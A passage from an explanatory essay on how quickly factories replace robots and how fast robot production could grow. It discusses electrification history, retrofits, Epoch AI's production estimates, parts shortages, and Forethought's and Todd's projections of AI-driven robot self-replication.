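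Fast progress can also make a buyer wait. In 1976 the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued that firms may hold back from a new technology because they expect a better version soon. Suppose a factory's old cell has become expensive to run, at $60,000 a year, so a new one would save $35,000. Waiting a year means losing that saving. In return, the factory keeps $12,000 in interest on the $150,000 and can buy the cell for less:

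- If the price falls by 3% a year, waiting gains $12,000 + $4,500 = $16,500, and the factory should buy now.
- If the price falls by 20% a year, waiting gains $12,000 + $30,000 = $42,000, and the factory should wait.

After a year at the faster rate, the cell costs $120,000. Waiting another year would gain only $33,600, less than the $35,000 saving, so the factory stops waiting and buys. A rapid fall in prices can therefore delay sales and then bring a rush of orders, so a year or two of weak robot sales would not by itself show that the technology had stalled.

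Both effects depend on what owners expect. Someone who believes that robots will double in quality every year should want to recover the cost of a new one within a few years, and will reject a project that takes 12 years to do so. Renting shifts the risk of obsolescence to the robot's owner, who then has to charge enough rent to cover the expected loss in value.

### Factory electrification

The electric motor is the classic case of slow replacement. Stanford economic historian Paul David described it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories. Their share didn't pass half until around 1920, about four decades after the first stations opened.

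A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned shafts along the ceilings. Belts carried the motion from the shafts down to the machines. Engineers put the machines that needed the most power close to the engine, and owners built factories with several storeys to keep the shafts short. All the shafts turned whenever any machine was in use.

At first, many factories replaced the steam engine with electric motors that each drove a group of machines through the existing shafts and belts. This saved some energy but left the building and layout unchanged. The larger gains came with unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. Without overhead shafts, a factory could arrange machines in the order the work was done, use lighter single-storey buildings, install cranes, and stop one section without stopping the rest.

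Owners often needed a new building to get those gains, and the old one was still serviceable. David argued, by the same logic as Salter, that it didn't pay to scrap such plants while they could cover their running costs. Fast-growing industries such as electrical machinery and transport equipment, which were building new plants anyway, electrified early.

Long-lived equipment can't fully explain why factories were slow to electrify. The power capacity of American factories roughly tripled between 1899 and 1919. If electric motors had supplied all of the increase, they would have reached about two-thirds of the total even if factories had kept every steam engine, but their actual share was just over half. Many firms buying new equipment must therefore still have chosen steam or water power. Electricity was expensive until utilities built larger stations, and few architects and engineers knew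 how to design a factory for unit drive.

Manufacturing productivity grew about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the decade before. David found that growth in electric motor capacity could statistically account for about half of this acceleration. That is a correlation, and other changes in the 1920s, including new management methods, may have contributed to the acceleration.

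Factories face a similar choice with robots that have better AI as they did with the first electric motors. They can gain a little by putting a more capable arm where a worker or an older arm stood, or they can redesign the whole line around what the new robots can do. The 31-year life of factory buildings and the 12-year life of robots both slow a redesign. The comparison has limits, since most factories already have electricity, computers and flexible floor space, and a robot that can work in spaces designed for people would require less rebuilding than the switch to a separate motor for each machine did.

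### Retrofits and software updates

An owner can also improve a machine without replacing it. The body of a milling machine is mostly cast iron, which lasts for decades, while the electronics age much faster. A retrofit keeps the casting and replaces the computer control, motors, drives and wiring. Technicians may also restore the sliding surfaces and replace worn screws. Retrofitting a large machine usually costs much less than buying a new one, and it doesn't require new foundations.

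A workshop can similarly refurbish a robot arm by replacing worn gears and cables, installing a newer controller, or adding sensors or a new hand. Müller gives refurbishment as a reason why robots outlast their tax lives. But a retrofit can't raise an arm's payload much, because payload depends on the motors, gears and structure together. And once the maker stops supplying spare parts, one failed circuit board can put an otherwise working arm permanently out of use.

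In the earlier example, suppose a $30,000 retrofit with cameras and a computer cuts the old cell's running cost from $40,000 a year to $28,000. Spread over five years at 8% interest, the retrofit costs about $7,500 a year. The total is about $35,500 a year, less than the $40,000 for leaving the cell as it is and much less than the $44,900 for a new cell.

Software updates can reduce the lag further, since developers can send one to a whole fleet at once. The reduction depends on how much of the progress is in software and how many robots can receive the updates. With a four-year doubling time and additions of 15% a year, the average robot was 46% as good as the best. If half of the rate of improvement came from software and every installed robot received it, only the hardware would lag, and the average would rise to 63%. If only 40% of robots, spread evenly across all ages, could receive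 the updates, the average would be 53%. The real benefit would be smaller, because the robots that can't receive them are mostly the older ones, which have the most to gain.

Retrofits and updates also delay the purchase of new hardware. Once the factory has paid for its retrofit, that money is spent too, and keeping the old cell costs only $28,000 a year. To be worth buying, a new $150,000 cell would have to cost less than $8,100 a year to run, compared with $20,100 before the retrofit. The factory gets the better software years earlier but keeps the old motors and gears longer.

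## How fast robot production could grow, and whether AI could speed it up

How quickly factories can modernise depends partly on how many new robots manufacturers can build. At recent growth rates, annual output of robot arms doubles about every eight years, while output of humanoids has been doubling every six months. Some researchers expect AI to speed up production much further, first by managing factories better and later by controlling robots that build more robots.

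### Robots made in 2025

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates the output of five kinds of robot and its growth since 2022. It assumes throughout that human engineers, managers and workers run the factories.

| Robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of annual output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
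| Robot arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

Production of humanoid robots has been doubling about as fast as METR's time horizon has since 2019. But Denain and Rivière warn against relying on this trend, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, not productive work. If the trend continued, makers would produce about 75 million humanoids in 2031.

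They consider the trend for four-legged robots more reliable, although their total of 81,000 for 2025 may be too high. They give Unitree about 40% of the world market, but its accounts show that it sold 23,000 four-legged robots that year, only 28% of that total. If the 40% is right, the total was closer to 58,000.

Their projections for the larger categories don't match their own growth rates. They expect 593 million wheeled robots in 2031, which would require output to double about every 17 months instead of every three and a half years, as their growth rate implies.

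### What wars did to production

Demand for robots could jump if they became able to do most manual work. To estimate how quickly manufacturers could respond, Denain and Rivière looked at wars that suddenly raised demand for complicated goods. The table shows how many times larger output became each year, before and after the jump in demand.

| Product | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
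| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small camera-guided drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They concluded that a shock could multiply the annual growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. This range excludes the highest ratio, for rubber, and the lowest, for drones.

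Robot arm output now grows by a factor of about 1.09 a year. Multiplying that factor by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 1.5 to 2.4, so output would double in 10 to 20 months. Denain and Rivière give 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots together, and five to eight months for four-legged robots.

Robot companies can't order carmakers to build their products, as wartime governments could with tanks. Even with government money, the American synthetic rubber industry took four years to grow from almost nothing. But a robot that could replace manual workers might attract far more investment than any of these products did. The comparisons show that production of complicated goods can grow this fast, but not whether robot makers could get the factories and parts they need.

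### Building or converting a factory

Tesla went from breaking ground in Shanghai to trial production of cars in eight months. Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory in China would take six to nine months if money were not a constraint, compared with the usual 10 to 12. In most Western countries it would take two years or more. Besides putting up the building, a company has to install and qualify precision equipment and train the workers.

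Western manufacturers could save time by converting car plants, which takes six to ten months in the United States. Ford, for example, converted its three-million-square-foot Louisville plant from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Conversion would save less time in China, where a new factory can be ready almost as quickly.

Denain and Rivière estimated how much factory space robot makers would need, using Agility Robotics' RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory with a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. They assumed it could actually make about 6,000 a year, or 0.09 per square foot, which is close to a car plant's 0.1 vehicles per square foot. At that density, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, which they compare to 20 of Tesla's largest plants.

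RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 humanoids a year. If other factories matched its output per square foot at 500 a year, making ten million humanoids a year would take 1.4 billion square feet of factory space. Low demand may explain much of the gap between RoboFab's output per square foot and the estimate's, but the estimate still assumes more output per square foot than any humanoid factory seems to have reached.

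The workforce estimate is also optimistic. Denain and Rivière expect that 40,000 people could build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. RoboFab is planned to have 500 employees, and running their factories with as many people per square foot would take almost 800,000. Larger factories should need fewer people per robot, but even the top of their range is less than a sixth of that total.

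### The shortage of reducers

Robots would use only a small share of the world's cameras, batteries and bearings. Even a million humanoids a year would need less than 0.1% of the seven billion cameras manufacturers make annually. Precision reducers are much scarcer. Denain and Rivière divided world output of each type of reducer by the number in a fairly simple humanoid.

| Type of reducer | World output per year | Number per humanoid | Humanoids per year |
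|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

The supply of planetary and cycloidal reducers limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the output of 2025. If output kept doubling every six months, makers would reach that limit in two and a half years.

The real limit is lower because the calculation counts every reducer as available for humanoids, but other machines need them too. A typical industrial arm has six joints with a reducer in each, so the 570,000 arms made in 2025 may have used as many as 3.4 million reducers.

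More dexterous hands would add to the shortage. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, according to Denain and Rivière. If each actuator needed its own strain wave reducer, the present supply would be enough for only about 107,000 robots a year. The reducers would also have to be much smaller than those in other joints, so existing suppliers might not be able to make them. But warehouse and light factory work may not need such hands.

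Suppliers can expand because making reducers doesn't require the clean rooms or nanometre precision that chip factories need. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under current plans. They think it could grow 10- to 30-fold after a surge in demand.

### Three years after a surge in demand

Denain and Rivière considered what would happen if demand surged at the end of 2027. They assumed that makers would be producing about 200,000 humanoids a year by then, and that growth in output would already have slowed to a doubling every nine months. They then applied the wartime ratios for three years and estimated that output would reach 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

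They then lowered this estimate to allow for the time needed to build factories and the limited supply of parts. Companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity, leaving about two years of full-speed growth. A fourfold increase in reducer supply would support about two million humanoids a year. They concluded that 1.5 to 3 million was "clearly achievable" and that 5 to 10 million was plausible if suppliers expanded aggressively. More than 15 million would require unusually good luck and probably robots with simple hands. These are annual rates at the end of 2030, so the number built during that year would be lower.

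The lowest range doesn't depend on the wartime comparisons. Growing from 200,000 robots a year to between 1.5 and 3 million in three years means doubling every 9 to 12 months, which is no faster than the assumed pre-surge trend. Makers would first have to reach 200,000, though, which is more than 12 times their 2025 output.

Humanoid makers would also need more torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's force and position. The world makes only enough of these parts for 1.25 million humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think public data understate the supply, but makers could still face shortages well before they reached three million.

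### Factory output against factory capital

Denain and Rivière left out the possibility that robots could help build more robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that Forethought calls rough, tries to estimate how fast production could grow if robots did.

Forethought expects AI to begin by directing human workers. It estimates that better instructions could double output per worker, that better management could triple the output of firms, and that office workers moving to manual jobs could double the workforce. Together these changes would produce a one-time increase in physical output of about tenfold. Doubling the workforce looks doubtful, because manual workers far outnumber office workers worldwide and many office workers would not want to switch.

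After that, robots would take over the physical work, including making robots and factories. Forethought made two estimates of how long such a system would take to double, assuming today's machines and plentiful AI to control them.

The first estimate compares what factories produce with what they are worth. If K is the value of the capital and Y is the value it adds each year, making an equal amount of new capital takes

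T = K / Y

A $1 billion factory that adds $1 billion of value a year could pay for a copy of itself in one year. (Forethought's summary table has this fraction upside down, but its worked examples are correct.)

American manufacturing added $2.68 trillion of value in 2022, according to official figures in the Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry, value added, in current dollars* (2025). It used $5.46 trillion of physical capital, according to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which reproduces the BEA's data. Forethought mistakenly gives these figures as $2.6 billion and $5.4 billion, but the error doesn't affect the ratio of capital to annual value added, which is about two years.

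The capital figure also includes intellectual property, such as software and research results, which makes up a third of the total according to NIST (2024). Buildings make up 35% and equipment 32%. AI-run factories might not have to pay for the same designs again, and counting only physical capital would shorten the estimate to 1.4 years.

But the BEA values old machines at their depreciated worth, and copying a factory would require new ones. Based on the BEA's depreciation rates for metalworking machinery, new equipment would cost about twice as much, which brings the estimate back to about two years.

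The simple formula also doesn't account for new machines being able to make more machines straight away. If factories reinvest everything they produce, capital grows continuously at a rate of Y/K and doubles in (K/Y) × ln 2 years. The last column of the table makes this correction but doesn't allow for replacing worn-out equipment, which would lengthen the times somewhat.

| Capital counted | Value | K/Y | Doubling time with reinvestment |
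|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | $5.5 trillion | 2.0 years | 1.4 years |
| Buildings and equipment | $3.6 trillion | 1.4 years | 0.9 years |
| The same, with equipment at its price when new | $5.3 trillion | 2.0 years | 1.4 years |

Company accounts suggest an even smaller amount of capital. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Financial Report* gives $2.37 trillion of property, plant and equipment for manufacturing corporations at the end of 2025. Accountants generally record what a company originally paid, minus depreciation, so this figure understates the cost of rebuilding everything.

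A more serious omission is that the table leaves out the capital of suppliers such as mines, power stations and railways, which factories need in order to copy themselves. NIST estimates that for every dollar of value American manufacturers added in 2022, other industries added 81 cents in supplying them. The United States also imported about a fifth of its intermediate goods.

Forethought adjusted its two-year estimate for several factors. Building complex factories quickly may cost more. The calculation also leaves out the cost of human labour, but Forethought expects continuous operation to more than offset this. Refineries and chemical plants would gain less because they already run day and night. Forethought also thinks that better management by AI could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which brings its final estimate to a year or less. Most of the reduction comes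 from this assumed factor rather than from the data.

### A robot's earnings against its cost

The second estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to earn the cost of another one. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot would work three times as many hours and be twice as productive, so its work would be worth six times as much, or $240,000 a year. If a robot costs $100,000, it would earn enough to buy another in five months.

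That calculation treats factory space as something that robot makers can rent. If the number of robots doubled every few months, makers would have to build new factories and recover the cost much sooner. Suppose 30% of a robot's cost pays for factories and machines, which makers normally write off over ten years. If that cost has to be recovered within one doubling time T, it rises by a factor of 10/T. In thousands of dollars, the robot has paid for its replacement when

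240T = 70 + 30 × (10/T)

The solution is about 1.3 years. If the whole $100,000 were spent on factories and machines, it would be two years. Forethought also adds an allowance for the expense of building factories quickly, and estimates one to two years. It then halves this estimate, assuming AI replaces the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's cost, and again gets about a year or less.

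The result depends much more on what the robot can do than on its price. Unitree's humanoids already sold for an average of $24,000 in 2025, but they could not do a factory worker's job. A robot that did five hours of human work a day, like the slow one in the earlier example, would earn about $25,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would take four years to earn the price of a replacement, not counting the cost of new factories.

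Millions of robots doing the same work would also push down wages for that work, so each robot would earn less than $240,000. Buyers also can't purchase more robots than factories can make, however much money the robots earn. Forethought itself gives this method less weight than the first.

### One year or a few years

Forethought gives two different estimates of how quickly the number of robots might at first double. The main text gives about one year, while the end of the appendix gives "a few years" before using one year again in the next calculation. After ten years, there would be about 1,000 times as many robots with a one-year doubling time, but only about ten times as many with a three-year doubling time.

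Forethought expects growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper to make. If the cost of robots and their factories halves, the same resources can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. Based on learning curves from other industries, Forethought estimated that costs would halve after one to five doublings in the number of robots.

If the growth rate doubles after every k doublings, each doubling takes 2^(−1/k) times as long as the one before. The table shows how long ten doublings would take.

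| Doublings needed to halve cost | Learning rate | 1,000-fold growth if the first doubling takes 1 year | If it takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 years | 6 years |
| 3 | 21% | 4.4 years | 13 years |
| 5 | 13% | 5.8 years | 17 years |
| No learning | 0% | 10 years | 30 years |

Forethought says it has no trustworthy data for robots, and its figure of one doubling comes from ARK Invest. The learning rate of Unitree's four-legged robots corresponds to five doublings, and that of its humanoids to nearly ten, which is outside Forethought's range. Forethought lists 0.2 doublings for Moore's law, but that figure isn't directly comparable because it counts cumulative research spending instead of units produced.

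A very capable AI might learn more from each robot than human engineers do. Forethought's critics argue that this would make the learning curve steeper. A possible reply is that it would lower costs only once. Suppose costs fall 20% each time the total number of robots built doubles. If AI learned ten times as much from each robot, that would be like having built ten times as many, which would roughly halve the cost. After that, costs would still fall 20% per doubling.

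The critics answer that good engineers can avoid some of the trial and error. For example, someone who understands the forces in a bridge can build a safe one on the first attempt, while a builder without that knowledge may fail many times. Nobody has observed how such an AI would learn, so choosing between these views is largely guesswork.

### Todd's billion robots a year

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, arrives at much larger numbers in *How quickly could robots scale up?* He starts with humanoids that cost $100,000 each and an annual output of 10,000. With a learning rate of 20%, a 1,000-fold increase in production would cut the cost to about $10,000. Because a humanoid contains about a tenth of the material in a car, he thinks it could eventually cost a tenth of that, or $1,000. He doubles this to $2,000 in case the parts for fine movement remain expensive.

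The learning rate alone gives a similar result. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes about 17 doublings, which would reduce the cost of a robot from $100,000 to about $2,500. But the cost would be about $9,900 at the 13% learning rate of Unitree's four-legged robots, and about $30,000 at the 7% rate of its humanoids.

Todd also estimates what an hour of a robot's work would cost. A $10,000 robot that works continuously for three years costs about 40 cents an hour, and maintenance doubles that. Electricity adds about three cents. Running the AI might cost $10 an hour at first, but if that cost falls by two-thirds each year, it would be below two cents within six years. The total would then be under $1 an hour, or about 20 cents for a $2,000 robot.

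The robot would run for more than 26,000 hours in three years of continuous work. If its joints failed as often as those in the earlier six-joint example, it would need about 16 repairs in that time. Todd's maintenance budget for a $10,000 robot would cover about $630 per repair, including the technician's time, leaving nothing for worn hands.

Todd estimates robot production by comparing the weight of robots with that of cars. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which together weigh 135 million tonnes. If converted car plants could process half that weight into 80-kilogram robots, they would make about 840 million a year, which he rounds to a billion. He thinks this might take less than five years but could take much longer.

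Weight is a poor guide to how many robots a factory can make. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory would make about as many robots per square foot as a car plant makes cars. Converting every car plant in the world would therefore yield around 80 million humanoids a year, a tenth of Todd's figure. A billion humanoids with 22 reducers each would also need about 1,300 times the current output of reducers.

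If makers can't use car plants, doubling robot production every year from 10,000 to a billion would take 17 years. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make this 2 to 10 times faster, which would cut the time to between 2 and 8 years. He gives no calculation for that speedup.

### Mines and power stations

Even if robots could build their own factories, they would still need metal and electricity. According to industry averages cited by critics of Forethought's estimate, a new mine takes more than ten years to get from exploration to a feasibility study, 1.8 years to plan and permit, and 2.6 years to build. The critics argue that robot production can't double every year if mining takes so much longer to expand.

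A long construction time doesn't by itself limit the growth rate, because companies can start many mines at once. If a mine takes three years to build and demand doubles every year, companies need to start enough mines now to supply eight times today's demand. If planning and construction together take 4.4 years, they need to prepare for 21 times today's demand, and they must already know where the deposits are. If they also need ten years to find the deposits, they have to prepare for more than 20,000 times today's demand, and no investor would fund that based on a forecast.

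Early robot production would not need new mines for most materials. Ten million humanoids of 80 kilograms each weigh 0.8 million tonnes, less than 1% of the weight of the cars made in a year. Some materials, such as the rare earths in motor magnets, could run short sooner. Factories, power lines and data centres would need far more metal than the robots.

Powering the robots would also be a modest problem at first. At Todd's figure of 300 watts each, ten million humanoids would use three gigawatts, the output of about three large nuclear reactors. A billion would use 300 gigawatts, a little under a tenth of the world's average electricity consumption. Making the robots and their factories would take more electricity.

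Energy could set a firmer limit if the system had to power its own growth. A solar panel takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it, so a system powered only by its own panels could not double faster than that with present technology. Some plants double within days, so physics doesn't rule out much faster growth, but no one has built a solar panel that recovers its manufacturing energy within a week.

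In response to worries about resources, Forethought argues that shortages have never capped economic growth. When a material became scarce, companies found more of it, used less or switched to something else. But they usually had years or decades to do so, so this history is weak evidence about an economy in which demand for a metal doubles every year.

Finance could add to the delay. If investors could earn 30% a year from robots, a mine that took 4.4 years to open would have to return more than three dollars for each dollar spent at the start to match that. High returns on robots might cover this, but investors would put their money into quicker projects first.

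### Tests that take time

A reader of Todd's original post argued that factories are rarely the bottleneck. The reader expected robot makers to struggle instead with getting materials through several layers of suppliers, assembling robots precisely, and calibrating and running in each one before delivery. The reader compared humanoids with chip-making chambers and surgical robots, which can cost $3 million, and estimated that mass production would take 20 years.

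Unitree already sells thousands of humanoids a year, so makers no longer have to build them one by one in laboratories. This is strong evidence against the most pessimistic part of this argument. The reader also had in mind a robot with 240 independent movements, several times as many as most humanoids have. The concern about testing applies more to robots that have to work reliably for years.

Test-running each robot before delivery would not slow the growth of production much, because a factory can test many at once. If every robot ran for two days, a company making ten million a year would need about 55,000 test stations. The stations would cost money and take up space, but the testing would delay each robot by only two days.

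A durability test of a new design is harder to shorten. Running a joint for 10,000 hours takes almost 14 months. Testing 100 joints for 100 hours each gives the same total, but it won't reveal a part that wears out after 5,000 hours. Engineers can raise the load to make parts wear faster. Doubling the load cuts the life to an eighth by the rule for ball bearings, so the test would take about seven weeks. But the extra load might cause failures that would never occur in normal use, such as overheated grease.

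AI could help with durability testing by predicting wear in simulation and choosing which designs to test. Makers can also keep producing a proven design while they test its successor, so durability tests limit how fast robots improve more than how many companies can build. But the acceleration Forethought describes depends on robots becoming cheaper to make with every few doublings in their number. If that number doubled every few months, makers would have to either use new designs before the tests were finished or keep building old ones while they waited.

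### Steps that still need people

Automating most of a process can speed up the whole much less than it speeds up the automated part. If machines do 90% of the work ten times faster and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole job goes 5.3 times faster. Even if the machines took no time, it would go only ten times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. It also applies to the robot cell described earlier, where removing all the time for design and ramp-up would still leave 16 of the 32 weeks.

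Economists have applied similar reasoning to the whole economy. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti model production as a chain of tasks that can't easily replace one another. Growth accelerates in their model, but slowly, because output still depends on the tasks that people do. In a simple case with two equally important tasks, output might be

Y = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

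where a is the amount of one task and b the amount of the other. If both start at 1, output is 1. If robots then increase a without limit and b stays at 1, output never exceeds 2. If b is the installation of machines by human technicians, for example, a flood of cheap parts would at most double the number of working machines.

Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) reaches a different conclusion because it assumes that computing power can eventually do every task that growth depends on. Those tasks then stop being bottlenecks, even if people still do some less essential work. For factories, that would require robots that can do every necessary physical job, including repairs and installation, and today's robots are far from that.

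Even partial automation may be enough in the early years, because a step that needs people limits production only when there are no more people to hire. At Denain and Rivière's upper estimate, making ten million humanoids a year would take 120,000 factory workers, so making a billion a year would take 12 million. If robots did 95% of that work, the remaining 5% would need 600,000 people, fewer than the world's car industry employs. These figures cover only the factories that make the finished robots, and suppliers would need many more workers. Hiring also can't shorten steps such as letting concrete set or waiting for a permit.

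### Critics who expect faster growth

Other critics think Forethought's estimates are too slow. Forethought suggests that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks, based on how fast animals multiply. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. Forethought treats these rates as an upper bound. The critics object that evolution didn't design animals to multiply as fast as physics allows, so a superintelligent AI might make robots multiply faster than animals do.

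Some people expect AI to skip large robots and grow machines from living cells, or build them atom by atom. Such machines would not need reducers, car plants or a worldwide supply chain. Flies show that small physical systems can copy themselves quickly, but they can do so because they eat material that other organisms have already made, and they can't make a motor or a machine tool. Nobody has shown a small system that copies itself quickly and can also build the equipment of a modern economy.

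A nearer possibility is that companies build large numbers of robots before the AI is ready. A software update could then make them all useful at once, much as Tesla updates cars already on the road. If companies had built three million humanoids by then, the number of useful ones could jump from almost zero to three million without any change in production. The hardware would already have to be good enough, and customers would have to buy the robots before they could do much work, as today's humanoid buyers are doing on a small scale.
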